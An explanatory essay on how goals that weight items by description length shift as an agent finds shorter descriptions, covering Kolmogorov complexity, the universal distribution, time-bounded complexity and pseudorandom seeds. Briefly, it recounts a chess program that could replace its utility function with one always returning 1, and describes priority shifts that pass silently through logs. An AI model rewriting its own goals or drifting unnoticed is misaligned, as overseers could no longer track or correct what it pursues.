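# Values that shift as an agent compresses better and learns more

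## Goals, description length and limited reasoning

Some goals give a thing more weight the more simply the agent can describe it. The weight then depends partly on the thing and partly on the agent's skill at finding short descriptions, which can improve.

Suppose a machine maintains two large archives and gives more effort to whichever has the simpler description. At first, its best description of archive A takes 10 million bits and its best description of archive B takes 9 million, so B gets more effort. After a month, the machine notices that a long stretch of A follows from a rule it had overlooked. Its best description of A now takes only 6 million bits, so A gets more effort, even though no records were added or changed and the instructions stayed the same.

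How can a shorter description, more thinking time or a better model of the world change what an agent works for, and which proposed goals allow this change? When is the change harmless, and how could anyone detect it? The answers draw on decision theory, the mathematics of description length and the study of artificial agents, and the subject has no single founding work.

### Utility and expected utility

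A utility function gives each outcome a number, with larger numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent is unsure where an act will lead, the standard theory tells it to multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the act with the highest total. That total is the expected utility of the act:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$.

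The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone going on a long walk with a 0.6 chance of rain. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry without an umbrella is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are still ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so the walker leaves it.

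So the spacing of the utilities matters as well as their order. But multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes a choice. Similarly, the agent acts as before if all of a goal's weights (the factors by which it multiplies the value of each item) are multiplied by the same positive number, but doubling only one weight can change a decision.

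An agent may think simple worlds are more probable, or it may care more about what happens in them. The formula multiplies probability by how much the agent cares, so either can lead to the same choices.

### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

The description length of an object is the number of bits in a program or code that reproduces it exactly. In a language with a suitable command, a line such as *print "01" 500,000 times* produces a string of a million alternating bits, and at eight bits a character that line takes about 200 bits. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than the full list of flips.

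The "almost certainly" follows from a counting argument. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, and each program prints at most one string. Among million-bit strings, fewer than one in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself. The same argument answers a question in *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015), which asks readers why they shouldn't buy software that promises to shrink every sufficiently long file to 90% of its size.

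The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and halts. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes it as the ultimate limit on how far a general-purpose compressor can shrink a file. K usually refers to programs that mark their own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. A plainer version drops this requirement and gives slightly smaller values. The points below about languages, computation and proof hold for both versions, but the link between K and probability requires the first.

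K(x) depends on the programming language, though only up to a point. Suppose someone has the shortest program for x in Pascal and wants one in another language. They can write a Pascal interpreter in that language and put it in front of the Pascal program, much as a self-extracting archive carries its own decompressor. The new program is longer than the old one by the length of the interpreter, whatever x is. An interpreter in the opposite direction gives the reverse bound. Hence the standard result, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state as

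$$|K_1(x) - K_2(x)| \le C$$

where C depends on the two languages and not on x.

How reassuring this is depends on the comparison. A constant of a few thousand bits is negligible compared with the length of a record of a million coin flips. But if two objects differ in complexity by only 50 bits, changing the language can easily reverse which one counts as simpler, because the two lengths may move in opposite directions and shift the gap between them by as much as 2C. The choice of language is therefore part of the goal, and changing the language later changes the goal. The language stays fixed in everything that follows.

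### Why no agent can finish the calculation

Running all programs, shortest first, until one prints x is not a reliable way to find K(x), because some programs run forever and no general procedure can tell which ones. A very short program that has been running for a year might still print x.

No program, however clever, can compute K for every string. Suppose one did, and suppose for illustration that it was a million bits long. Another program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. This second program would need the million bits, a few lines for the search, and about thirty bits to write down the number one billion. A program of little more than a million bits would therefore print a string that no program of a billion bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. If the program for K were longer, a larger target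 would produce the same contradiction. Shen points out that this is a formal version of the Berry paradox, which concerns "the least whole number no English phrase of twelve words picks out". That phrase itself has twelve words, so a twelve-word phrase picks out the number after all.

In *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, Vitányi (2020) gives a stronger form of the result: a program that returns answers for infinitely many strings must get some of them wrong. Individual cases can still be solvable, especially very small ones.

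An agent can approach K(x) from above. It runs every program up to slightly more than the length of x for a limited number of steps, keeps the shortest one that has printed x, then raises the limit and tries again. Its estimate L_t(x), the length of the shortest program for x found by time t, is never less than K(x) and never rises. Vitányi proves that this exhaustive search eventually reaches K(x), but also shows that no procedure can tell in general whether it has, since such a procedure could be used to compute K. No fixed amount of running time brings the estimate close for every string either, because there are always infinitely many strings for which it is still too high.

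Formal proof doesn't help much either. For any formal theory whose theorems are all true, there is a limit above which the theory can't prove a lower bound on the complexity of any particular object. Shen's rough estimate is that this limit is at most 100,000 for most natural choices of theory and language. The million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity above 100,000, but neither formal arithmetic nor set theory can prove it. An agent that has tried for years to shorten a long description may have excellent reasons to think it never will. But if the object's complexity is above the limit, the agent can't prove that no shorter description exists, so it can't prove that a weight based on its shortest known description has stopped changing.

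Vitányi describes an assumption, from earlier work with Cilibrasi on sorting files by how well they compress, that natural data contain mainly regularities that a good compressor finds, and no complicated mathematical constructs such as the digits of π. If so, the compressed size of a file is not far above its complexity. The assumption seems reasonable for the files on a hard disk, but it is much less reasonable for a goal that ranges over all possible worlds or programs, because the agent then has to weigh constructs like π.

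### The universal distribution

A fair coin produces a run of one hundred 1s with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, which is also the probability of any other particular string of a hundred bits. Still, anyone who saw the run would suspect that some simple process had produced it. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, use this example to introduce the universal distribution, which turns the suspicion into a number. Feed a universal computer with coin flips in place of a program. The universal probability of x is the chance that the computer prints x and halts:

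$$m(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over every program p that makes the computer U output x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's probability, so the shortest programs contribute most, and m(x) equals 2 to the power of minus K(x), up to a constant factor. Using the figures above, the alternating string has a probability of very roughly 2⁻²⁰⁰, and the coin-flip string has one near 2 to the power of minus a million.

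The distribution is called "universal" because, for any computable probability distribution P, m(x) is at least P(x) times a fixed fraction that depends only on how complex P is. This let Ray Solomonoff, who introduced the idea in the 1960s, use it as a general starting point for prediction. Several proposed goals use the same halving rule for their weights.

Like K, the distribution is uncomputable. The agent's estimates of it are too low, and they rise as the agent finds more programs that print x. The constant factor may also be large. Vitányi argues that in the standard proof it corresponds to far more than 100 bits, which is too much to support any conclusion about strings whose complexity is below 20 bits.

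### Logical uncertainty and ontology

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes someone who knows a computer's program completely but is still unsure of its output. If the input came from a coin toss they didn't see, they have to look, because thinking won't help. But they may also be unsure because the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and they haven't done the calculation themselves. This second kind is called logical uncertainty, meaning that the answer follows from what the person already knows and they could find it by thinking alone.

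Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, considers a more distant digit, the 10¹⁰⁰th. Most people would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about one tenth, although the digit is not random. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) says its authors knew of no result on whether anyone can guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps.

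Ordinary probability theory does not allow an agent to be uncertain about a statement that follows from what it already knows. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. A true statement about a digit of π follows from arithmetic, so an agent that obeyed this rule perfectly would have to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues propose logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproved statements, as a partial remedy.

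Once the language is fixed, the value of K(x) is also a logical fact. An agent that holds all of x in memory needs no more observations, but it may still not know how simple x is. Enough computation settles any given digit of π, but more computation can lower the agent's estimate of K(x) and usually can't show that the estimate is final.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists logical uncertainty among the problems of an agent that is part of its world and too small to hold an exact model of it. It also lists a problem with the agent's ontology, the set of things and states it uses to model the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental, and its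 new model may not mention them at all. It faces an ontological crisis because its goal refers to things that its model no longer contains.

### Three ways a goal can come to act differently

An agent's goal may be edited, possibly by the agent itself. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) describe a chess program that submits its moves as text and discovers a bug in the interface. By sending the right command, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, after which it has no reason to play well. In their formal model, each action combines something done to the world with a choice of utility function for the next step. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of such changes and judges the future by its current utility function.

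An agent may also learn facts about the world. Suppose the walker with the umbrella hears a forecast that lowers the chance of rain from 0.6 to 0.4. Leaving the umbrella now scores 6 and taking it scores 5, so the walker leaves it behind. The walker's behaviour has changed, but the utilities are the same, so we wouldn't say that the goal has shifted.

The machine with the two archives fits neither description. Its own reasoning changed the relative weights of A and B, without new facts from outside or any rewriting of its instructions. We can call this reweighting. The result of Everitt and colleagues does not protect against it, because their utility functions depend only on the record of the agent's actions and observations, not on how long the agent has thought about that record. They also remark that a standard learning program which changes its responses as it learns has not modified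 its policy, because one fixed rule from histories to actions covers all the changes. By similar reasoning, the archive machine has kept its goal throughout, since its instruction was always to favour the archive with the simpler description. Whether this is the right way to see it depends on whether the instruction meant the shortest description that exists or the shortest one the machine has found.

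Reweighting and learning about the world can happen together. Suppose new records arrive in archive A and reveal a regularity that was also present in the old ones. The machine learns something about the world and also finds a shorter description of records it already held. Garrabrant and colleagues observe that in practice reasoners usually face a mix of empirical and logical uncertainty, so this is probably the common case. A change of ontology like the one de Blanc describes can be a large instance of it. Observations lead the agent to adopt a new physics, whose concepts may shorten its descriptions of some things a great deal and of others hardly at all.

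## How a better compressor changes the weights

The machine with the two archives only had to know which description was shorter. Other goals are more finely graded and, like the universal distribution, halve an item's weight for every extra bit in its description. Because no agent can compute the length of the shortest possible description in general, it has to use the shortest one it has found. Item i then gets the weight

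$$w_t(i) = 2^{-L_t(i)}$$

and its share is that weight divided by the sum of all the weights:

$$s_t(i) = \frac{2^{-L_t(i)}}{\sum_j 2^{-L_t(j)}}$$

We can call this a plug-in weight, because the agent plugs its best estimate into a formula that may have been meant for K.

Small differences in description length produce large differences in weight. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) applies the same formula to a small collection of programs that generate sequences from a three-letter alphabet. Each letter specified in a program takes 1.585 bits, and a few more bits specify the program's type. The weights add up to 0.8208, so dividing each by 0.8208 turns them into shares. The simplest program gets about 117,000 times the weight of the most complex, although their lengths differ by less than 17 bits. These weights are fixed because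 anyone can read the lengths directly from the programs. An agent that has to search for its descriptions may later find shorter ones, and its weights would then change.

### The search and the missing stopping rule

The agent finds its descriptions with the search above. In round t, it runs every candidate program for t steps and keeps the shortest one that has printed x. Until a candidate prints x, the agent uses a program that contains x in full.

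The estimate L_t(x) can't rise, because a program that prints x within t steps also does so within t + 1. It must eventually reach K(x), because the shortest program for x halts after some number of steps T, and the search has found it by round T. Shen adds that the values are whole numbers, so the estimate can't keep approaching K(x) forever by smaller and smaller amounts. An agent with a 43-bit description can improve on it at most 43 times, but the wait for the next improvement can be arbitrarily long.

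No computable rule can determine in general when the estimate has reached K(x), since an agent could then compute K by searching until the rule returned yes. A rule that returns yes only in clear cases, and otherwise returns nothing, can confirm K(x) for only finitely many strings if it is never wrong. If it did so for infinitely many, the search would give correct values of K for all of them, which the stronger theorem that Vitányi proves also excludes.

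In practice nobody runs every program, because the number of candidates doubles with each extra bit of length. Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The KoLMogorov Test*, instead ask a language model for a short program that prints a given sequence. They run the program and use the sequence itself if the output is wrong. Their opening example is a sequence of 74 numbers that takes 592 bits to write out. The standard compressor gzip, which looks mainly for repetitions, can't shorten it. A language model that predicts each number from the ones before needs 416 bits, and a program that uses several runs of evenly spaced numbers in the sequence needs 320.

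Under the weight formula, shortening the encoding of this sequence from 416 bits to 320 would multiply its weight by 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸. This figure is only illustrative because one length leaves out the language model and the other leaves out the interpreter, which a recipient would need to recover the sequence.

### Two projects

Suppose an agent divides its time between two projects. Its shortest known description of project A is 40 bits long, and its shortest known description of project B is 43 bits long. The weights are 2⁻⁴⁰ and 2⁻⁴³, a ratio of 8 to 1, so A gets 8/9 of the agent's time, or 88.9%.

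The agent then finds a 35-bit description of B. A's weight is still 2⁻⁴⁰, but B's has gone up by a factor of 256. The ratio of A's weight to B's is now 1 to 32, so A's share is 1/33, or 3.0%. The agent moves almost all of its time to B, though neither project has changed.

The same thing happens if the agent has to choose one project instead of dividing its time. At first it would choose B only if B offered more than eight times as much benefit as A, but now it chooses B if B offers more than 1/32 as much.

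The general rule follows from the logarithm of the ratio:

$$\log_2 \frac{w_t(A)}{w_t(B)} = L_t(B) - L_t(A)$$

Between any two times, this logarithm changes by the number of bits saved on A minus the number saved on B. In the example, the agent saved nothing on A and 8 bits on B, so the logarithm went from 3 to −5. Equal savings everywhere leave the relative weights unchanged, so if the agent had saved 8 bits on both, the ratio would still be 8 to 1.

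The ratio stays the same only if both descriptions shrink by the same number of bits, rather than the same percentage. If the archive machine shortened its original descriptions of 10 million and 9 million bits by 10% each, it would save 1 million bits on one and 900,000 on the other. Under the halving rule, that would change the ratio by a factor of 2 to the power of 100,000. With objects of this size, whichever archive has the shorter description gets practically all the weight, until the other archive's description becomes the shorter one.

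The equal-savings rule has an exception. Suppose the agent multiplies the benefits of projects A and B by their raw weights, then subtracts the cost of electricity, which has no such weight. If it saves 10 bits on each project, both benefits count 1,024 times as much while the cost of electricity stays the same, so the agent may start spending far more on electricity. Using shares instead of raw weights avoids this.

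A project can also lose nearly all its share because of a discovery about another project. If a project C with a 42-bit description is added to the original pair, A starts with 72.7% of the total weight, C with 18.2% and B with 9.1%. After the discovery about B, A has 3.0%, C has about 0.8% and B has the rest. A still has four times the weight of C.

### Better descriptions, worse shares

Known descriptions only get shorter, so raw weights only go up, though an item's share of the total can rise or fall. Suppose there are again only A and B, and the agent later finds a 31-bit description of A. Suppose also that 31 bits for A and 35 for B are the shortest possible lengths, though the agent can't know this.

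| | Shortest known for A | Shortest known for B | Weights, A to B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 bits | 43 bits | 8 to 1 | 88.9% |
| After the discovery about B | 40 bits | 35 bits | 1 to 32 | 3.0% |
| After the discovery about A | 31 bits | 35 bits | 16 to 1 | 94.1% |

In the middle row, the agent knows more than it did at the start and its estimate of B's weight is exactly right, but A's share is much further from its final value than before. Judged by the true weights, an agent that acted on the middle row would have done better if it had never found the shorter description of B.

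The universal distribution behaves the same way. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) uses a close relative of m(x) for sequences that may continue, which a program can approximate steadily from below. The paper proves that no program can do this for the conditional version, the probability of what comes next given what has come so far. According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), the normalised version, which rescales the values to behave as ordinary probabilities, is computable only in the limit. As Neth (2022) explains in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, this means that some algorithm converges to the right value but needn't get closer at every step.

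### Why savings are rarely equal

A better compressor will probably shorten some descriptions by more bits than others, which changes their relative weights. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) treats scientific laws as short programs that compress observations. Newton's law of gravity greatly shortens a record of falling apples, but it does not shorten a record of the quantum fluctuations of the apples' atoms.

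The gain from a better compressor also depends on the kind of data. According to *OmniZip* (2026), pretrained language models compress ordinary text more effectively than other learned compressors but bring only modest gains on gene sequences. The best specialised text compressors it lists reduce a large sample of Wikipedia to about 0.85 bits per character. Near-record results for gene sequences are around 1.75 bits per letter, compared with 2 for a simple four-letter code. An agent that replaced gzip with a language model would therefore probably shift weight away from things it describes with gene sequences and towards things it describes in prose.

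*Golfing ARC-AGI with a Evolutionary Agentic Loop* (2025) gives a more direct example, from a programming contest. It describes an agent that used a language model to write the shortest possible Python programs for 400 grid puzzles. The agent kept the shortest correct program for each puzzle and kept trying to beat it. For three of the puzzles, successive programs shrank from 168 bytes to 111 (a saving of 57), from 208 to 139 (69) and from 152 to 47 (105). If the puzzles had been items in a goal with plug-in weights, the difference of 48 bytes, or 384 bits, between the first and third savings would have changed the ratio of those two puzzles' weights by a factor of about 10¹¹⁵.

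Other contestants had already published programs of 99, 121 and 47 bytes for these three puzzles, so the agent could still save at least 12 bytes on the first and 18 on the second. An agent searching on its own would have no published lengths to compare against. These programs only had to pass each puzzle's test cases, not reproduce a fixed file, but they show how uneven the savings from a single search can be. Even a small saving can matter, since the 8 bits that moved the agent from project A to project B are only one character of Python.

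Some savings come all at once after years without progress. A widely used American standard for digital signatures, adopted in 2000, contains several "seeds", 160-bit strings that help fix its mathematical constants. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. One story was that an employee had derived them from a joke sentence. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reports that a team from Anthropic found that they came from an ordinary random-number generator started from the clock. The seed of the best-known curve, P-256, is the 1,842nd candidate the generator produces when started at 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997. Valsorda checked this by reimplementing the procedure.

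It takes about 26 bits to pick out one second in 1997 or 1998 and 11 bits to write the number 1,842, so 37 bits plus the code for the generator can replace the seed's 160 bits. In a language with the generator built in, the description of an item that includes this seed would shrink by nearly 123 bits, which multiplies the item's weight by about 10³⁷. In a language without it, the generator's code might use up the whole saving on a single seed, though one copy would serve for any number of seeds. The seed looked like a string with no short description for 26 years because limited computing power hides patterns of this kind.

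### Changing the language

A change of language can have the same effect without any discovery. It can shift the gap between two lengths by up to 2C bits, where C is the length of the interpreter between the languages, and so change the ratio of the two weights by a factor of up to 2²ᶜ. If C is 4, the factor is 256, enough to turn a ratio of 8 to 1 into 1 to 32. Real interpreters are much longer than 4 bits, so the possible change is much larger.

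In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney (2005) raises this objection to using the universal distribution to measure how much of reality each possible universe makes up. Finney knew of no principle that picks out the right language. Neth gives the example of a perverse language in which a string of ten zeros followed by ones is simpler than a string of only zeros.

Some general-purpose languages don't satisfy the bound. Vitányi describes a machine that runs a program only if the program appears twice in a row. It can compute anything, but every description is twice as long. The two projects would then take 80 and 86 bits, and the original ratio would be 64 to 1 instead of 8 to 1.

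An agent could also change its language by accident. Suppose it builds a library of useful routines and stops counting the library's length when it measures new descriptions. Its descriptions get shorter, partly because it now measures them in a richer language, and some may even fall below K in the old language. To keep the language fixed, the agent has to include in each description the parts of the library it uses.

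### Why the change is silent

The formula for the agent's goal, the code that computes it, and any statement of the goal in words are the same before and after the discovery about B. The discovery changes only an entry in the agent's record of its shortest descriptions.

In the programming contest, whenever a program passed the tests and was shorter than the previous best, the agent saved it to its database. If a goal took its weights from that database, each save could change the agent's priorities, but it would look like a routine update in the log.

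Checking for errors wouldn't help either, because the agent can run the 35-bit program and confirm that it produces B. Yoran and colleagues count this as an advantage of using compression to test language models, because a program either prints the sequence or it doesn't, so there are no false positives. But a check that confirms the program is correct also gives the agent no reason to reject the new weight as a mistake.

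### Three readings of the weight

Whether the goal itself has changed depends on what the weight was supposed to be.

The proper weight of i may be 2^(-K(i)), where K(i) is the true Kolmogorov complexity of i, in which case no weight ever changes. The 35-bit description shows that the agent had been giving B at most 1/256 of its proper weight, and the move from A to B is an attempt to correct this. The later discovery about A would then show that the correction made things worse. An agent that understood its goal this way might not want to use plug-in weights, and could instead average over what it thinks the true weights might be.

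Alternatively, the weight may depend on the shortest program that produces the item within a fixed computing budget, say a million steps. Neth describes a similar measure, bounded Kolmogorov complexity, which takes the shortest program found when the search stops at a set time. The budget needn't depend on how long the agent has been thinking, so this weight is also constant. In principle the search ends, because the agent can run every shorter program for a million steps and then be certain. For a 43-bit description, that means fewer than nine trillion programs, and a machine doing a trillion steps a second could run them all in about a hundred days. For a 100-bit description, it would take tens of quadrillions of years, so the agent's estimates can keep changing on this reading too.

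The budget also determines which discoveries affect the weights. If the 35-bit program for B needs a billion steps, finding it makes no difference under a budget of a million, and A keeps its 88.9%. The goal must therefore state the budget as a number. A budget of "as much computing as the agent can do" would tie the weights to its hardware. The measure of description length that Finzi and colleagues use for agents with limited time can only stay the same or fall as the time limit grows. With a budget tied to hardware, a faster computer could therefore change all the weights themselves, not just the agent's estimates of them.

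Choosing a budget is as arbitrary as choosing a language, and more data may not make the choice matter less. Neth shows that two computable approximations to the universal distribution can fail to converge, even when given the same evidence.

On the third reading, the weight is 2 to the power of minus L_t(i), where L_t(i) is the length of the agent's current best description of i. This is the only reading on which finding a shorter description changes the weight by definition. Schmidhuber similarly defines beauty relative to an observer at a particular time. Among comparable patterns, the most beautiful is the one with the shortest description given what the observer's compressor has learned so far. For example, a compressor that has seen many faces can store a typical face and encode only how a new one differs from it.

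With a compressor like this, a description can also get longer. Short codes are scarce, so a compressor that learns to give shorter codes to new kinds of faces may have to give longer codes to some of the old ones. The rule that L_t never rises assumes that the agent keeps its old descriptions and can still decode them.

An agent with plug-in weights moves its hours from A to B in the same way on the first and third readings, so its behaviour at that moment can't show which goal it has. The readings differ in how the agent should judge its past choices. If the weight that counted was always the true one, the hours it gave to A may have been a mistake. If the weight that counted was its best description at the time, it was right to spend them on A and is now right to spend its hours on B.

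## Patterns that limited computing power hides

A goal that specifies a computing budget has constant weights, but the agent still has to discover them. For some strings, the right program is short and runs in a fraction of a second, but every known way of finding it would take longer than the age of the universe. Until the agent finds that program, its estimate of the weight can be too low by a factor with hundreds of thousands of digits, and the agent may have no reason to suspect the error.

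### Definitions that charge for time

Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity counts only the programs that finish within a budget. Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, define it as

$$K^t(x) = \min_p \{\, \ell(p) : p \text{ outputs } x \text{ in at most } t(n) \text{ steps} \,\}$$

where n is the length of x. The budget t is a function such as n³, so longer strings get more time. It has nothing to do with the t in L_t(x), which is how long the agent has been searching.

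A change of language matters even more here than for K, because an interpreter takes time to run as well as bits to write down. In Lu and Oliveira's bound, the running time can grow from t to a constant times t log t. A program that finishes within the time limit in one language may therefore exceed it in another.

A fixed budget is also abrupt, since a program that needs one step too many doesn't count at all. Leonid Levin's alternative, written Kt, has no cut-off and adds the logarithm of the running time to the length:

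$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\, \ell(p) + \log_2 t(p,x) \,\}$$

Here t(p,x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x, so each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the total. (Logical depth, which some agents value directly, instead measures how long an object's shortest programs take to run.) If the 35-bit program for project B takes a billion steps, its total is about 35 + 30 = 65 bits. The old 43-bit program has a lower total if it runs in under about four million steps, and then discovering the 35-bit program changes nothing.

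Under Kt, an agent may not even be able to confirm a short description that it is given. Liu and Pass (2023) point out in *Toward Basing Cryptography on the Hardness of EXP* that a string may have a short program that takes very long to run. For example, a 100-bit program that prints a 1,000-bit string after 2¹⁰⁰ steps would bring the string's Kt down to 200, but nobody could run it to check.

A speed prior applies the same charge to the universal distribution. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define one version as

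$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

where the sum runs over the programs that print x. A program that takes a thousand times as long contributes a thousandth as much. All the strings that no program can print within a million steps together get a probability of at most one in a million. Schmidhuber's original speed prior, from 2002, has 2 to the power of −2ℓ(p) in the numerator, up to a constant factor, and so penalises length more heavily. A goal could weight possible worlds by a speed prior just as it could by the universal distribution.

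Unlike K, all these quantities are computable. But Filan and colleagues prove that no program computes either speed prior in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the string's length n. Their method for S_Kt takes doubly exponential time, which grows roughly like 2^(2ⁿ). Below, a "fast" program is one that runs in polynomial time, possibly using random numbers.

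### A million bits from a short seed

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one that no fast program can tell apart from coin flips. In the definition that Finzi and colleagues use, a fast program may do slightly better than chance, but its advantage must shrink faster than one over any power of the seed's length. One common design encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key, and joins the results. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but most cryptographers believe they do, and modern cryptography depends on their existence.

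Fast compressors can rarely shorten the output of a secure generator by much. A compressor almost never saves more than 20 bits on a sequence of coin flips. If a fast compressor saved that much on even one generator output in a hundred, anyone could use it to tell the outputs from coin flips, and the generator would not be secure.

The same argument rules out gradual progress. An agent that uses fast methods can't expect its estimate to fall from a million bits to 900,000 and then to 500,000. The estimate stays near a million until the agent obtains the seed or breaks the generator, and then drops all at once.

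Suppose a generator with 2,000 bits of code stretches a 256-bit seed into a million-bit string. The agent's shortest known description of the string is about a million bits long before the agent finds the seed and 2,256 bits long afterwards. Under the halving rule, the string's weight rises by a factor of about 10 to the power of 300,000. If the only other item in the goal has a 500,000-bit description, the string's share of the total weight rises from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

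An agent that knew the generator could check a single seed in a fraction of a second, but trying them all would take more than 10⁵¹ years, even at a billion billion seeds a second.

If the generator finishes within the budget, K^t was never more than 2,256 bits. Writing the budget into the goal fixed the true weight, but the agent's estimate of it was still off by a factor of 10^300,000. These figures are only illustrative, because the definition of security is asymptotic. It describes what happens as seeds get longer and guarantees nothing about 256-bit seeds.

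An encrypted file is an everyday example of such a string. It looks like noise to anyone without the key, so even a good compressor can miss its regularities. With the key, the file's description can be little longer than that of the text inside. If archive A were encrypted, the machine with the two archives could change its priorities when it found the password.

Whoever made the string may have kept the seed. They could reveal it whenever a change in the agent's priorities would suit them, and the agent would check the seed and find that it generates the string.

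### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

K^t gives no hint that the generator's output looks random, because a short, fast program prints it. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of what an observer with limited time can make of data. It uses a two-part code, in which the sender transmits a model of the data and then the data encoded with that model. A model here is a program P that can, within T steps, draw a sample or calculate the probability of any given string. The code for a string x takes log₂ 1/P(x) bits, so probable strings get short codes. The best model minimises the total:

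$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \{\, \ell(P) + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)] \,\}$$

X is a source that produces strings at random, and the expectation is an average over those strings. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best model the epiplexity of the source, S_T(X). It measures the structure that an observer can learn in the time available. The second term, evaluated for the best model, is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), which measures the part that still looks like noise.

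For a source that tosses a fair coin for each of n bits, the best model is very short and the entropy is n bits. For a source that prints 0101… or 1010… with equal probability, the best model is also short, and the entropy is only the one bit needed to specify which sequence occurred. Finzi and colleagues contrast pictures of animals, which contain a lot of learnable structure, with configuration files full of randomly generated keys, which contain almost none.

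Their Theorem 9 covers pseudorandom generators. Let G be a secure generator that stretches a random k-bit seed, U_k, to n bits, and let ε(k) be the largest advantage that a fast test can have. Then for observers limited to polynomial time,

$$n - 2 - n\,\varepsilon(k) < H_{\text{poly}}(G(U_k)) \le n + c$$

where c is a constant. The epiplexity is at most c + nε(k). If nε(k) is negligible in the example above, at least 999,998 of the million bits count as noise and there is almost nothing to learn. Ordinary Shannon entropy, which takes no account of computing time, would be 256 bits.

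K^t measures a program for one specific string, so that program can contain the string's seed. A model in the two-part code has to cover everything the source might produce, so it can't contain the seed of each string. To give the actual outputs a high probability, the model would have to compute whether a string comes from some seed, and no fast program can do that for a secure generator.

A goal could use time-bounded entropy instead of K^t. Finding one seed would then not change the weight, because the entropy is a property of the source, not of the particular string. But an encrypted library would still count as noise after the agent had found the key. Finzi and colleagues also define a conditional version that treats a given string, such as a key, as known. With that version, finding the key would change the weight again.

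The agent would have to estimate the entropy in any case. Finzi and colleagues consider a direct search over programs intractable, so they use neural networks as the models and get upper bounds and rough proxies. A better network can shorten the total code, so these estimates also change as the agent improves.

### Could a cleverer search help?

Instead of trying every program, an agent might look for a method that finds the shortest one directly. Whether such a method exists depends on whether there are one-way functions, which is probably the most important open question in cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since recovering the primes from the product seems to be hard on ordinary computers, but nobody has proved that any one-way function exists.

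Liu and Pass (2020) prove in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is "mildly hard on average". This means that, for some polynomial p, every fast algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings once n is large enough. The equivalence holds for every polynomial budget t(n) of at least (1 + δ)n steps, where δ is any positive constant.

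One half of the proof shows how to compute K^t using a method for reversing functions. The function to reverse takes a number m and an m-bit program, runs the program for t steps, and returns m and the program's output. Reversing it on m and x means finding an m-bit program that prints x within t steps. An agent that could do this would try m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the first m that worked would be K^t(x).

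The other half starts from the known result that one-way functions can be used to build secure generators. An algorithm for K^t would return low values for a generator's outputs and high values for nearly all strings of coin flips, which is the kind of test a secure generator has to withstand. But an algorithm could be right about most strings and still be wrong about every output, because outputs are so rare. Liu and Pass solve this with a special generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and keeps nearly all of the seed's randomness, so its outputs are less rare.

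Even mild hardness can matter. An agent that always gives a string's own length as its complexity will usually be close, since strings with much shorter descriptions are rare, but it will misjudge those rare strings, which have the large weights under the halving rule.

Liu and Pass also show that approximation doesn't avoid the problem. If one-way functions exist, then for any constant d it is mildly hard on average even to get within d log₂ n bits of K^t. An error of that size changes the weight by a factor of nᵈ, which is 10¹² for million-bit strings and d = 2, although the hardness result is again asymptotic. Finding the shortest program is at least as hard, in this average sense, as finding its length.

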